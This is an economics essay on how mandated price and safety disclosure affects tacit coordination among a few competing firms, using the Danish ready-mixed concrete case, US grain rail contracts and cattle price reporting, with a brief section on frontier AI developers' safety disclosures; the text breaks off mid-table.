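# Mandated disclosure among a few competing firms and its effect on competition

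## How rivals use what they are made to publish

Mandated disclosure is a legal duty on firms to publish specified information or report it to an authority. Governments have required it of petrol stations, railways, meat packers, concrete makers and drug companies, usually so that buyers can compare offers or officials can spot a danger. Newer laws require frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, to disclose information about risk tests, safeguards and incidents.

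Many of these firms operate in an oligopoly, a market with so few sellers that each must consider how the others will react. Customers use published prices to find a bargain, while rivals use them to find out whether another seller has started to undercut. Overgaard and Møllgaard (2007), in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, observe that consumer agencies tend to think of the customer, while antitrust agencies, which enforce competition law, tend to think of the rival. Both kinds of agency can be right about the same market, since customers and rivals see the same prices.

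### Why sellers hold back and why each is tempted to cheat

When a few firms repeatedly sell nearly the same product to the same customers, their joint profit is highest if they all charge what a monopolist would charge. Agreeing to do so is explicit collusion, which is normally illegal. Firms can also keep prices high without an agreement, when each avoids cutting its price because it expects the others to respond with cuts of their own. This is tacit coordination, which economists more often call "tacit collusion". Green, Marshall and Marx (2013), in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly*, give the simple example of two petrol stations that can see each other's prices and change their own at once. A station would gain almost nothing by cutting its price, because the other would match the cut before many drivers had turned in, so both may well charge the monopoly price without communicating.

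Few sellers can watch each other closely. When the price is well above cost, each extra sale is profitable, so a firm gains by quietly offering a discount to some of its rivals' customers while the rest of the market keeps paying the high price. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, made this the central problem of the subject. He assumed that oligopolists would like to collude and asked why they so often fail. Collusion needs enforcement because each member can profit by breaking the agreement. Stigler argued that enforcement is essentially a matter of detecting price cuts, because the other firms will match any cut they know about.

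Firms could avoid having to police each other's prices by fixing market shares or assigning every customer to one seller. Both methods leave evidence that a competition authority can find, so firms that want to avoid legal action have to police prices instead. Buyers are the best source of information about discounts, but a buyer who reveals one may find that the seller withdraws it, and some buyers invent discounts to see who will match them. A firm knows how many customers it has lost, but customers also leave for ordinary reasons. The *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) likens the firm to a dice player who expects to lose 15 rounds in 50. A player who loses 20 may just be unlucky, but one who loses 400 in 1,000 has reason to quit, because bad luck is much less likely to explain the same rate of losses over so many rounds.

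Stigler calculated how much business a secret price-cutter could gain before its rivals had good statistical grounds for suspicion. With ten sellers, 100 buyers and a 90 per cent chance that a buyer returns to its usual seller, the price-cutter could take extra business worth 5.4 per cent of its own average sales from any one rival, or about 50 per cent from all nine. If the nine pooled their records, it could gain only about 29 per cent unnoticed.

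The size of the customer matters too. If each customer who receives a secret discount has a 1 per cent chance of letting a rival hear of it, a firm that favours 100 customers runs a 63 per cent risk of discovery, and one that favours 1,000 is almost certain to be discovered. Secret discounts therefore go to a few large buyers, and small buyers pay the full price. Stigler also predicted that collusion works best against buyers who report prices fully and correctly, such as governments that buy by sealed bid. Officials open the bids in public, with each bidder's name, price and specifications, which he called "the ideal instrument for the detection of price-cutting". To test the theory, he used the discounts that American steel makers gave in 1939. These averaged 0.9 to 8.8 per cent off list price, depending on the product, and were larger where the prices that buyers paid varied more. Stigler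 described his findings as fairly favourable to the theory but not strong support for it.

One reason rivals need the state's help to watch each other is that a firm that cuts its price in secret will also lie about it. In the 1990s, shipping lines that carried about 70 per cent of the trade between Northern Europe and the United States tried to solve this problem privately. They proposed an enforcement body with access to every member's documents and the power to fine a member $100,000 to $150,000 for breaking the common tariff. The European Commission prohibited the scheme in 1998. Overgaard and Møllgaard remark that it might be ideal for sellers if a government agency required firms to publish actual transaction prices and prosecuted those who reported falsely.

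### How long a cheat can stay hidden

Three equal firms share a monthly profit of 90, so each earns 30 as long as none cuts its price. If one secretly cuts its price, it takes the whole 90 each month until the others notice, after a detection lag of L months. Prices then collapse, and no firm earns anything from then on. A sum due next month is worth d times the same sum today, where d, the monthly discount factor, lies between 0 and 1.

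Holding back for good is worth

30 + 30d + 30d² + … = 30 / (1 − d).

Cheating is worth

90 + 90d + … + 90d^(L−1) = 90(1 − d^L) / (1 − d).

Holding back pays at least as well if 30 ≥ 90(1 − d^L), which rearranges to d^L ≥ 2/3. With n equal firms each receives 1/n of the total, and the condition becomes

d^L ≥ 1 − 1/n.

If d is 0.95, restraint among three firms holds with a lag of seven months but not eight, because 0.95 to the seventh power is 0.698, above the required 0.667, and 0.95 to the eighth is 0.663. With five firms, the required value rises to 0.8, and restraint holds with a lag of four months (0.815) but not five (0.774). The requirement is higher because each of the five gives up a smaller share by cheating and has more of the market to capture.

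| Firms | Value of holding back | Longest lag restraint survives | Value of cheating at that lag | Value of cheating with one month more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 13 months | 876 | 922 |
| 3 | 600 | 7 months | 543 | 606 |
| 5 | 360 | 4 months | 334 | 407 |

The example is a special case of a condition that Overgaard and Møllgaard derive for oligopolies in general. Restraint can last if d^L ≥ T/(T + A), where T is the temptation (the extra profit from a month of undetected cheating) and A is the reward for adherence (the monthly profit a firm loses once the arrangement breaks down). Here T is 90 − 30 = 60 and A is 30 − 0 = 30, so d^L must be at least 60/90.

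They also treat detection as a matter of chance. If rivals have a probability q of noticing each month's cheating, the condition becomes d ≥ T/(T + qA). Restraint then survives in the three-firm market if q is at least about 10 per cent, and with five firms if q is at least about 21 per cent. Even incomplete information can therefore be enough to sustain restraint.

A monthly discount factor of 0.95 implies a rate of about 85 per cent a year, which is steep if interest is the only reason for impatience. It is easier to defend where firms doubt that the market will last in its present form. At 0.99, three firms could tolerate a lag of 40 months. A law that speeds up detection therefore matters most to firms near the longest lag they can tolerate. At 0.95, cutting the lag from nine months to one allows an arrangement among three firms to last when it would otherwise fail, but at three months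 the arrangement can already last without the cut.

Firms that could sustain an arrangement may also fail to reach one. Patient firms could settle on many different prices, and the condition doesn't determine which they would choose. Green and colleagues separate the problem of starting an arrangement from that of keeping it going, and note that the standard theorems about repeated competition deal only with the second. The petrol stations have an obvious price to settle on, but firms with complicated products and many kinds of customer may have to talk first, and then their conduct is no longer tacit.

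Some cartels have deliberately limited what their members know about each other. Members of an isostatic graphite cartel passed round a calculator into which each secretly entered its sales, so they all learned the total but not each other's figures. In *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) explain this by noting that firms can use information to detect cheating, to adjust the common price to market conditions, or to plan a better-timed breach. When each firm keeps to its home territory, the others can notice an intruder without exchanging data, and detailed sales figures mainly help firms see when a neighbour's territory is worth invading. This is an exception to Stigler, though it applies more to divided territories than to sellers who share the same customers, and the evidence is a set of case histories and a statistical correlation that they call weak.

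In laboratory experiments, the effect of disclosure also depends on what participants see. *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games* (Fiala and Suetens, 2017) combined 18 experimental studies of oligopoly with 71 studies in which players decide how much to pay into a common pot. Showing participants what everyone earned reduced collusion, while showing them what everyone chose tended to increase it. Earnings data likely reduce collusion because they show who profited by undercutting the others, which lets participants copy that strategy.

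### When buyers learn as well

In the example, the cheat took the whole market because every buyer heard of the lower price. Suppose instead that only half the buyers compare prices and the rest stay with their usual seller. A price cut then brings the cheat its own 30 plus half of its rivals' 60, so the temptation to cut falls from 60 to 30. Informing the remaining buyers would raise it back to 60. The argument for price-comparison sites is that they increase buyer-side transparency (how well customers can compare offers), which makes undercutting more profitable. Seller-side transparency (how well rivals see each other's choices) has the opposite effect, because it helps sellers refrain from undercutting each other.

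But buyers who never compare also reduce the loss from a breakdown. Each firm can still charge its own share of them the full price and earn 15 a month, so a cheat loses only 15. T/(T + A) is now 30/45, which is again 2/3, so the longest tolerable lag is still seven months. The ratio is unchanged because better-informed buyers have raised the reward for cheating and the punishment for it in the same proportion.

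In *Transparency and Tacit Collusion in a Differentiated Market*, Schultz (2002) finds this cancelling-out in the limiting case of two sellers with identical goods. If their products differ, the extra gain from undercutting outweighs the harsher punishment, so informed buyers make coordination harder to sustain. In *Market Transparency*, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1999) find that partial transparency for buyers may be best for competition when there are few firms, and that full transparency becomes best as the number of firms grows. In a later survey of the theory, they put "few" at roughly two to five and report a consensus in the policy literature that informing buyers helps competition, provided that the firms do not learn correspondingly more.

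That proviso is hard to meet, because anyone can see a price on a public website. Schultz (2001), in *Transparency and Tacit Collusion*, concluded that when both buyers and firms learn more, the effect on buyers dominates and coordination becomes harder. Schultz (2017), in *Collusion in Markets with Imperfect Price Information on Both Sides*, reached a narrower conclusion from a model in which buyers and firms each notice a price only with some probability. Under two standard ways of modelling how information spreads, better information for both sides favours competition when firms are easier to inform than consumers. Presumably the firms already know most of what there is to know, so publication mainly informs buyers.

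Garrod and Olczak (2021), in *Supply- vs. Demand-Side Transparency*, reach the opposite result in a setting closer to Stigler's. Their firms monitor one another imperfectly, so they sometimes punish one another even when all are keeping to the arrangement. As monitoring becomes nearly perfect, the pro-competitive effect of informing buyers vanishes, and more transparency on both sides raises the profits that the firms can sustain. Under conditions they consider reasonable, the effect of informing sellers also outweighs that of informing buyers when monitoring is far from perfect. The results differ partly because Schultz measures how hard it is to sustain coordination, while Garrod and Olczak measure how much the firms can earn from it.

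There is no general rule, but it is useful to ask who lacked the information before a particular law took effect. Publishing prices mostly helps drivers if petrol stations can already read each other's signs but drivers cannot compare prices across a city. It mostly helps sellers if large buyers have been negotiating secret discounts.

### Which features of a disclosure matter

A figure that identifies a single firm is far more useful for policing than an industry total. The European Commission based a 1992 case on this difference, against an exchange through which eight makers and importers of tractors in the United Kingdom received each other's retail sales and market shares. The Commission objected that in such a concentrated market the exchange destroyed what hidden competition remained. It did not allege a price agreement or object to aggregate data. The firms replied that they needed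 the data to process warranty claims and monitor their sales staff, and the Commission answered that a firm's own figures and the industry total would be enough. But if there are only two firms, each can subtract its own sales from the total to find the other's. In two cases about paper products, the Commission wanted any published total to include the figures of at least three or four firms.

Firms can use information about the past to check on each other, and announcements about the future to reach an understanding in the first place. In the United States, eight major airlines published fares through a joint venture, the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, and attached first and last ticket dates to them. An airline that wanted to end a discount could announce a last ticket date in advance and wait. If the others followed, the discount ended. Otherwise the airline moved or removed the date,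 having lost no sales. Over several rounds, the airlines raised their cheapest fares by $20 each way on hundreds of routes, which was worth an estimated $7 million a month to one of them. The settlement with the Department of Justice banned the dates. Overgaard and Møllgaard would be much more lenient toward a public announcement that binds the firm to supply at the stated price, since customers can hold the firm to it.

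The speed of publication directly affects L. If a law requires firms to report each quarter's prices three months after the quarter ends, a price cut made on the first day of a quarter stays hidden for at most six months. That is short enough to sustain restraint among the three firms in the example but too long for the five. Daily publication would sustain restraint in either market, while a report published two years late would do little to help either group police price cuts.

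Disclosure helps buyers only if they can act on it before sellers react. A driver can use this morning's pump price, but a builder can do much less with last quarter's average price for a contract that somebody else negotiated, though a rival supplier will study it closely. In the standard cautionary example, Danish ready-mixed concrete prices rose after an authority began publishing them to help buyers. Potential entrants also read disclosures, and one that reveals high profits may attract new competitors, which a private exchange among the existing firms would not.

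### Price, research and safeguards

The condition d^L ≥ T/(T + A) contains no price, and Overgaard and Møllgaard note that the firms in their model might equally compete in advertising, capacity or research effort. What the firms compete in affects how easily rivals can tell what restraint would involve, how visible a breach is, and who is harmed.

With prices, buyers bear the cost. They pay the 90 a month in the example, and some people who would have bought at a lower price go without. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2007), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, define tacit collusion as the ability of oligopolists to raise prices, or more generally profits, to the detriment of consumers.

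The pace of research is harder to coordinate on. Stigler gave "directions of research" as his example of a subject on which rivals would struggle to find a common policy. A laboratory's progress is also difficult to see from outside, so rivals may be slow to notice that a firm has sped up. Punishment may not work either. A firm that cuts its price can expect its rivals to match the cut, but a firm that reaches a breakthrough first may keep its lead whatever they do. Publication can make coordination harder still by supplying race intelligence, which is information about how capable a competitor is, how fast it is moving or how it got there. A firm that learns it is close behind may speed up. Researchers have examined this possibility in models of AI races. Slower research makes buyers wait longer for improvements but spares people whom a hasty release would have harmed, so whether the public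 would want it depends on the product.

With safeguards, the public may gain from restraint among rivals. A firm pays for its own safety tests, but much of the benefit goes to people who never buy the product, so each firm has reason to test less than the public would want. A developer can cheat by skipping a test to release sooner. If its rivals expect that and skip theirs too, all of them may end up less careful than each would have chosen to be if the others had kept testing. In safety coordination, rivals keep to similar safeguards because each can see that the others do, which is the same mechanism that keeps the price of concrete high.

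Disclosure may also do nothing for safety. It can reassure each firm that its rivals are doing no more than the minimum, and a low standard can be as stable as a high one. An understanding among rivals about safeguards can also grow into one about delaying products or keeping out newcomers, which harms buyers much as a price agreement would. Much depends on what customers want. If they prefer the safer product, a published safety record gives each firm a commercial reason to improve its own, in addition to the pressure of being watched by rivals. If they mainly want the most capable product as soon as possible, informed buyers will reward the firm that skips safety testing.

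## Danish ready-mixed concrete, 1993 to 1996

Stigler regarded secret discounts as the usual way collusion breaks down, but the Danish Competition Council, the country's antitrust authority, took them as a sign that competition was weak. In October 1993 it decided to publish the prices individual concrete plants actually charged, so that builders could shop around. Within a year the published prices had risen by 15 to 20 per cent, while inflation was 1 to 2 per cent. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) concluded in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* that the Council had unwittingly helped the sellers to compete less.

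### The transparency principle

The Council was applying the Competition Act of 1990. The Act's purpose, stated in its first article, was to promote competition "through the largest possible transparency of competitive conditions" and through measures against restraints of trade. Under the Act, even an agreement between rivals to fix prices was not illegal in itself. The Council had to judge each case on its merits and could then order a firm to stop.

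Earlier Danish law had relied on negotiation and, if that failed, on direct control of prices. The 1990 Act was meant to rely more on market forces (OECD, 2000). The idea was that new sellers would enter if everyone could see high profits. The bill required the Council to publish studies that would promote transparency, and let it order firms to report their prices, margins and discounts on a continuing basis (Folketingstidende).

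The 1986 government white paper that led to the Act had a long chapter on the benefits of transparency. Albæk and colleagues found no mention in it of any harm, although Stigler had described the danger 22 years earlier. Danish critics warned of this danger from the start. They also thought it naive to expect new firms to enter the market, since established firms would try to keep them out. But the Council had few tools besides transparency. The OECD counts only one fine under the Act, of less than 15,000 kroner.

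### A few plants within reach of each building site

Ready-mixed concrete is a mixture of cement, gravel, sand and water, and a given grade is much the same whoever makes it. A lorry has about two hours to deliver it before it hardens, so a plant normally serves customers within about twenty miles. Denmark had 115 plants, but typically fewer than five could serve any one customer. In 1987 the largest firm within 20 kilometres of a plant had about 70 per cent of the local market on average, and many local markets had only one seller.

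Two firms had plants across the country. Unicon, which belonged to Denmark's only cement maker, had 37 per cent of national sales in 1987 and 43 per cent in 1989, mostly because it had bought the third-largest firm. The other, 4K, had 11 per cent in 1987. Independent local firms ran the remaining plants. Firms rarely entered or left the industry, so the same few sellers competed repeatedly.

These firms posted list prices that seldom changed and then gave individual customers confidential discounts. Unicon and 4K, whose list prices were almost identical in each region, generally had the highest list prices and gave the largest discounts. Discounts averaged between 25 and 31 per cent, depending on the grade, and the largest reached 38 per cent around Aarhus, the second-largest city. Rivals could therefore learn little from list prices about what customers paid.

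### What the Council published

The Council chose two standard grades, a weaker one for the foundations of family houses and a stronger one for uses such as staircases. It collected invoice prices from 18 plants: seven in and around Copenhagen, six in and around Aarhus, and five in Northern Jutland. For each plant it published the list price, the average price and the average of the five lowest prices. The figures covered the first month of a quarter and typically came out about three months later.

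The average of the five lowest prices was probably the most useful figure for rivals. If a plant gives a few builders a deep discount and charges the rest the usual price, its overall average hardly changes, but the average of its five lowest prices drops clearly. The figure was less useful to builders, who could see that someone had received a discount three months earlier but not whether the plant would offer them the same one now.

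Detecting a price cut could take longer than three months. A plant that began to undercut in February would miss the January sample and first appear in the April figures, which came out in July, about five months after the cut. In the earlier example, the limit on this lag was seven months for three equal firms, and the same formula gives five months for four. The example's discount factor is only an assumption, but on these numbers a quarterly report this slow is still fast enough for policing prices in a market with three or four sellers.

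### The jump in Aarhus

The average price of the two grades, weighted by the plants' turnover, rose by 19 per cent from January to October 1994 and then more or less levelled off. Over the first three quarters of the year, consumer prices rose by 1.9 per cent, wholesale prices rose by 1.6 per cent, and an index of housing construction costs hardly moved.

Much of the increase came from Aarhus. The six plants there had about 70 per cent of the weight in the average, and their prices rose much more than those in the other two regions. If Aarhus prices rose by 25 per cent, for example, prices at the other twelve plants would have risen by only about 5 per cent. The 19 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how much prices rose in Denmark as a whole.

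Albæk and colleagues looked closely at four of the six plants. They left out one that was more than 60 kilometres from Aarhus and another, about 40 kilometres north of the city, that belonged to Unicon and so was unlikely to compete hard with Unicon's plant in Aarhus. Unicon and 4K each had a plant in Aarhus, about two kilometres apart. A third seller owned the other two plants, which were 25 and 40 kilometres away.

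The timing of the jump fits the dates on which the Council released its figures.

| Month of the invoices | What the sellers had seen of each other's discounts | Prices of the weaker grade at the four plants |
|---|---|---|
| January 1994 | Nothing from the Council | Widely different from plant to plant |
| April 1994 | January figures, from 8 April | Lowest prices roughly unchanged, average prices slightly higher |
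| July 1994 | January figures, and April figures from 5 July | 20 to 25 per cent higher than in April |

Sellers could use the January figures for only part of April, and some of April's invoices probably came from contracts they had already signed. They received the April figures at the start of July, after almost three months to study the January ones. Prices then stayed near the new level, whereas a seasonal rise would probably have reversed in the winter.

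Prices also converged. Early in the period they varied by up to 30 per cent around the mean of the four plants, but by the end of 1995 they varied by only 2 to 4 per cent. The lowest prices rose towards the averages, which means the sellers had given up their largest discounts. The charts for the stronger grade in Albæk and colleagues' *Supplementary Materials* (1997) show broadly the same pattern.

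Prices in Aarhus converged as the cheap plants raised theirs. Convergence alone would also have been consistent with the Council's hopes, because if builders had used the figures to find the cheapest plant, the expensive plants would have had to cut their prices.

### Building upturn, capacity and costs

The most obvious ordinary explanation for higher prices in 1994 is a recovery in building, which clearly increased demand. A severe recession in Danish construction had reached its lowest point in the summer of 1993. Seasonally adjusted employment in the industry rose by 4.4 per cent between February and November 1994, and concrete output for the year was almost 20 per cent higher than in 1993.

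An increase in demand pushes prices up most when sellers are short of capacity, and Danish concrete makers had plenty to spare. Output in 1994 was still below its 1991 level. In 1987, when output was more than 50 per cent higher than in 1994, plants had used about 41 per cent of production capacity and 62 per cent of delivery capacity. Albæk and colleagues had heard of no significant cut in production capacity since then. A shortage of lorries was more likely, but the larger firms could have moved some from other regions or imported more.

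The recovery was not especially strong in Aarhus, either. The floor area on which builders started work rose by 75 per cent nationally from the first quarter of 1994 to the second, but by only 23 per cent in the county of Aarhus. Over the whole year it rose by 18 per cent nationally and 4 per cent in Aarhus. The county's share of the country's unemployed construction workers fell from 12.5 to 12.2 per cent between the first and second quarters, then rose to 13.0 per cent. On these figures, a local building boom cannot explain why prices jumped most in Aarhus.

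Costs do not explain the jump either. Wages and energy prices hardly changed between 1993 and 1994, and cement, the most important raw material, became cheaper. The cement maker that owned Unicon charged all concrete producers the same delivered price, so a change in cement costs would have affected Unicon's rivals too.

Albæk and colleagues reported in the February 1997 working-paper version of their study that the prices of various grades the Council left out had moved in line with the general price level. A shortage of lorries or a rush of building work should have raised those prices too. In the journal article, they reported that the published prices rose much faster than the average value of all concrete made in plants with more than five employees.

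This comparison is good evidence that publication mattered, but it also suggests a limit to the harm. Sellers may have moved some of their discounts from the two published grades to the others. A builder who bought several grades would then have paid more for some and less for others, and the 19 per cent would overstate the rise in his total bill. The average price for all concrete doesn't show whether this happened, because it covers the whole country and changes when builders switch between cheap and expensive grades.

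### Why Aarhus, and why the Council

Albæk and colleagues favor the explanation that publication let sellers see each other's discounts, so undercutting was no longer profitable. The differences between the regions support this explanation, although there are only three regions and Albæk and colleagues proposed it after seeing the prices. Around Aarhus, the sampled plants had nearly the whole market, so the published figures showed almost every discount that mattered. In Copenhagen, the Council sampled only half the plants, so a seller could still lose business to a rival whose prices it couldn't see. In Northern Jutland, the sampled plants were so far apart that some may have been local monopolies with few rivals to watch, and discounts were smaller from the start.

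The sellers could have exchanged the same figures through their trade association, Dansk Fabriksbetonforening, but the association told Albæk and colleagues that its members did not report their sales prices to it. The researchers think this was because the association, like the shipping lines, would have needed an expensive system of checks to catch false reports, and because the Council would probably have objected to an exchange run by the industry. The Council removed both obstacles by collecting the invoice prices itself, which gave the sellers figures they could trust at no legal risk.

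Publication could also have raised prices without any coordination among the sellers. In *Countervailing Power and Price Transparency*, Hviid and Møllgaard (2000) modelled sellers who bargain with business customers only once, so no one can be punished later. A discount that other customers can see affects more than that one sale, so the seller bargains harder. They found that greater transparency would most likely raise prices, and they related this to Danish practice in the 1990s. In the more cautious version they later published, Hviid and Møllgaard (2006) found that the overall effect on welfare is ambiguous.

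Harder bargaining would explain why the largest discounts disappeared. It explains less well why plants with different owners ended up charging within a few per cent of each other, or why prices rose so much more where the published figures covered nearly all the rivals. The two mechanisms may well have operated together. Builders would have been worse off under either, but the difference matters for policy because, if harder bargaining was the main cause, publishing discounts could raise prices even where a seller has no rival nearby.

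### How much the evidence can bear

The study uses seven rounds of figures, four from 1994 and three from 1995. Only the first round entirely predates publication, and by then the sellers had known for up to three months that the Council would publish. Albæk and colleagues had no prices from regions where the Council did not publish, and no figures on the costs or capacity of individual firms. The Council held some prices from before January 1994 but refused to release them because it had not collected them for publication.

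The most serious gap is the lack of prices from before January 1994. If the recession had set off a price war in Aarhus that was nearly over by then, prices would have recovered as building picked up, whether or not the Council had published anything. The evidence on spare plants and lorries doesn't rule this out, because the sellers could have raised their prices together without being short of capacity. A few years of earlier prices would show whether those of January 1994 were unusually low.

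Still, a price war would have had to end in the same few months that the first figures came out, mainly in the region where those figures covered almost all the sellers, and leave the unreported grades largely unaffected. That is possible but would require several coincidences. Publication seems likely to have raised the prices of the two grades around Aarhus, though the size of the effect is much less certain. The evidence for the other two regions is thin.

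Later writers have made the case sound more settled than it was. The OECD's *Price Transparency* (2001) repeats the finding without challenging it. Overgaard and Møllgaard, two of the original authors, later wrote that the Council had reported the prices of all four firms active around Aarhus, and that one could rule out a business upturn as the cause. The 1997 article, however, mentions another competitor near the city that the Council had not sampled, and says only that an upturn seemed to explain little. Neither later account adds new price data.

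### The end of the experiment

In December 1996 the Council decided to stop publishing. List prices and actual prices had moved closer together, as it had wanted, but it acknowledged that this was only because actual prices had risen. The last published figures were for November 1995, so the published record cannot show whether the discounts came back afterwards, which would have further tested the explanation.

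The Danish parliament passed a new Competition Act on 30 May 1997, and it took effect at the start of 1998. The new Act prohibited agreements that restrict competition, as European Union law did, and no longer had transparency as a goal. The concrete market was one example of the old Act's failures, but probably not the main reason for replacing it. A government committee had already drafted a new law in August 1995, and the OECD considered the old Act's lack of penalties a more important problem than its reliance on transparency.

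The Council's successor now uses the case as an example in its advice. *Prissignalering og prisgennemsigtighed* (2019), its paper on price signalling and price transparency, reports that the Council had expected better-informed buyers to strengthen competition and that average prices rose instead. The purpose clause of *The Danish Competition Act* (2024) refers to efficient use of resources through "workable competition" and does not mention transparency.

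## American grain freight and cattle: two disclosure laws for farmers

The Danish authority published prices so that builders could find cheaper concrete. When the United States Congress ordered disclosure in grain freight in 1986 and in the livestock trade in 1999, it instead wanted small farm businesses to see the terms on which large companies dealt, so that they could bargain for similar ones. The few powerful firms were railways selling transport in grain freight and meatpackers buying animals in the cattle trade.

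### Secret contracts on the railways

American railways traditionally carried grain at published rates, called tariffs, which were the same for every customer in a region. A country elevator buys grain from nearby farmers and loads it onto trains. Its owner could work out what his grain was worth by taking the price in a centre such as Kansas City and subtracting the tariff and the cost of storage. The Staggers Rail Act of 1980 allowed railways to sign confidential contracts with individual customers instead. Owners of small elevators feared that larger competitors would get secret discounts and outbid them for farmers' grain.

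Contracts spread quickly. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Effects of Disclosure Requirements on Railroad Grain Transportation Contracts* (1992), based largely on interviews with railways and their customers, counts about 600 new grain contracts a year up to 1983, 1,544 in 1984 and 3,337 in 1985. Large companies signed most of them, and between 1987 and 1989 a tenth of the contract holders had more than 55 per cent of the contracts.

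The 1980 Act already required railways to file a short public summary of each contract. In October 1986 Congress required more detail for grain contracts, disclosed in two tiers. Anyone could read a fuller summary, which named the customer and gave the crop, the route, the length of the contract, information about volume and the ordinary rate that would apply without the contract, but not the discounted rate. Only a grain shipper could see the actual rates and charges, and it had to petition the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railways' regulator, and show that the contract affected it and that it was ready, willing and able to ship on the terms in the summary.

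Although the summaries did not show railways their rivals' discounts, most shippers told the researchers that they could estimate a competitor's rate from the summaries, from bids for grain and from talking to customers. Large grain companies paid monitoring services in Washington to follow the filings, and one shipper used them to find markets it would otherwise have missed. Some contract holders listed routes and crops they did not intend to use, to disguise the real shipments. Rival railways could also see from the summaries whose contract was about to expire.

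### Fewer contracts, higher average rates

Shippers hardly ever used the second tier, and the Federal Railroad Administration found only one test case. But the threat of a petition worried the railways, because they might have to extend one shipper's discount to every shipper in a similar position. Shippers used the threat to bargain for lower contract rates, but the railways responded by offering fewer individual deals.

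Burlington Northern, the largest grain carrier, had almost stopped signing grain contracts by 1989. It moved its whole-grain traffic to tariffs and auctioned guaranteed places on future trains, publishing the results. Other railways dealt mainly with receivers, the mills and export terminals at the end of the line. All grain travelled at the tariff rate, and the receiver later collected a refund, often based on volume. This gave country elevators little ground to complain of discrimination. Some shippers said small elevators paid more, however, because receivers did not have to pass the refund on.

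Contract rates had typically been 4 to 6 cents a bushel below the tariff, so the return to tariffs pushed average rates up. Railways didn't need to coordinate for this to happen, just as Danish concrete prices could have risen because each seller bargained harder. Even if every elevator paid more, small ones may have gained relative to their larger competitors, since both groups reported that rates had become more equal, as Congress had wanted.

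The evidence conflicts on how far the railways retreated from contracts. The Federal Railroad Administration reported that the number of grain contracts fell sharply after 1986, but it found no evidence that the volume they covered fell, since the remaining contracts were larger. Ruppel and Fuller (1992), in *Information Impacts and Determinants of Information Selection*, cite an industry estimate that the share of rail grain under contract fell from 63 per cent in 1986 to 40 per cent in 1988. The volume under contract probably did fall. It could have held steady only if total rail grain traffic had grown by more than half in those two years, which is unlikely because traffic in 1988 was only 34 per cent above its level ten years earlier.

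In an earlier analysis with a colleague, Ruppel and Fuller had estimated changes in secret contract rates from the gaps between grain prices in different places along the main rail routes of the Plains. Freight accounts for much of these gaps, so they tend to change when rates do. The estimated rates, adjusted for inflation, rose slightly after disclosure began. The researchers thought that railways might have coordinated more easily once they could see more of each other's terms, and that the decline in contracts might also have contributed.

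In the 1992 article, however, Ruppel and Fuller listed other possible causes, including stronger export demand, higher costs for labour, fuel and materials, and seasonal changes in the demand for transport. American grain exports hit their low point for the decade in 1986 and recovered in 1987 and 1988, and the surplus of grain wagons that had kept rates down disappeared at about the same time. Rates would probably have risen even without a new law. A before-and-after comparison therefore cannot show how much of the rise came from disclosure and how much from the recovery. Barge and lorry operators carried the same crops but did not have to disclose their contracts, so their rates would have made a useful, if imperfect, comparison.

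### A market of six students on the telephone

To remove these other influences, Ruppel and Fuller set up a small market in the offices of a Texas university department. They ran 12 two-hour sessions, each with three student volunteers as buyers and three as sellers. On each side, one trader could handle half the market and the other two a quarter each. The students sat in separate rooms and negotiated by telephone, but could call only the other side, so sellers could not talk to each other. They kept a share of their trading profits, which averaged about $18.

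Each session had two training rounds followed by six ten-minute trading rounds. Twice in each session, the researchers repeated a round with the same supply and demand. In four sessions, the students received no information between the original round and the repeat. In another four, each student could ask for details of two earlier trades, such as a particular trader's highest price or largest sale. In the last four, every student received a list of all the trades in the previous round. The researchers compared how prices changed under the three treatments.

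Prices were about 3 cents higher under full disclosure, compared with an average price of 79 cents. Ruppel and Fuller describe this as some increase, but it was not statistically significant even at the lenient 10 per cent level. With only four sessions per treatment, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size or produced a difference that large by chance. Partial disclosure had no discernible effect on prices, though sellers sold less and earned slightly lower profits.

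Under partial disclosure, only seven of the 48 requests that student sellers made concerned another seller. They asked mostly about their customers, and slightly more often about the order of trades than about prices, so they do not seem to have been trying to police undercutting. But they had little future profit to protect by doing so, since they could look at past trades only twice in a session, the second time just before the final round. The experiment therefore tests how people bargain when they have just learned the previous round's prices, and it is weak evidence about railways that expect to compete for decades.

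The partial treatment also differed from the first tier, because students could ask for an actual price, which the public summaries left out. Ruppel and Fuller found more support in an experiment by Hong and Plott, who tested a proposal to make barge companies file new rates at least 15 days in advance. Prices were higher and trade was lower than under private negotiation. Under that rule, however, companies announced future prices, as the American airlines had done.

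### The same problem with buyers

In the cattle trade the few firms are the buyers, which economists call an oligopsony. The four largest packers' share of American beef packing rose from 25 per cent in 1977 to 71 per cent in 1992, and then stayed about level. A packer can quietly bid more for cattle to fill its plant while its rivals hold down what they pay, just as a seller can offer a secret discount.

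For decades the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) published cattle prices that traders reported voluntarily. Packers and feeders (feedlot owners, who fatten cattle for slaughter) increasingly used formulas that tied the price of an animal to the published average. Mathews, Brorsen and colleagues (2015) explain in *Mandatory Price Reporting, Market Efficiency, and Price Discovery in Livestock Markets* that a packer could report only its cheapest purchases, pull down the average and so pay less for all the cattle it bought by formula.

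Congress made reporting compulsory in 1999, and the system started in April 2001. Any plant that slaughters at least 125,000 cattle a year must report its purchase prices and quantities twice a day, including purchases under formulas and other contracts. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Did the Mandatory Requirement Aid the Market?* (2005), coverage rose from less than 60 per cent of commercial cattle slaughter to more than 90 per cent by early 2002. The department aims to publish the results within about an hour, so a packer can learn of higher bids while it is still buying for the week. The Danish concrete figures took three months to appear. Unlike those figures, the cattle reports do not identify firms.

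### Did packers compete less after 2001?

Cai, Stiegert and Koontz (2011), in *Oligopsony Fed Cattle Pricing*, looked for signs of coordination in the packers' weekly margins, or the value of the beef and by-products minus the price of the cattle. Their model assumes that the market moves between two hidden states. In one, packers compete hard for cattle and margins are thin. In the other, which the researchers call cooperative, packers bid less aggressively and margins are wide. The researchers used the margins to estimate which state the market was most likely in each week and how likely it was to stay there.

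The probability that a competitive market would stay competitive for another week fell from 0.973 before mandatory reporting to 0.933 under it. A state that continues with probability p each week lasts 1/(1 − p) weeks on average, so the average competitive spell shortened from 37 weeks to 15.

| | July 1992 to February 1999 | April 2001 to May 2010 |
|---|---|---|
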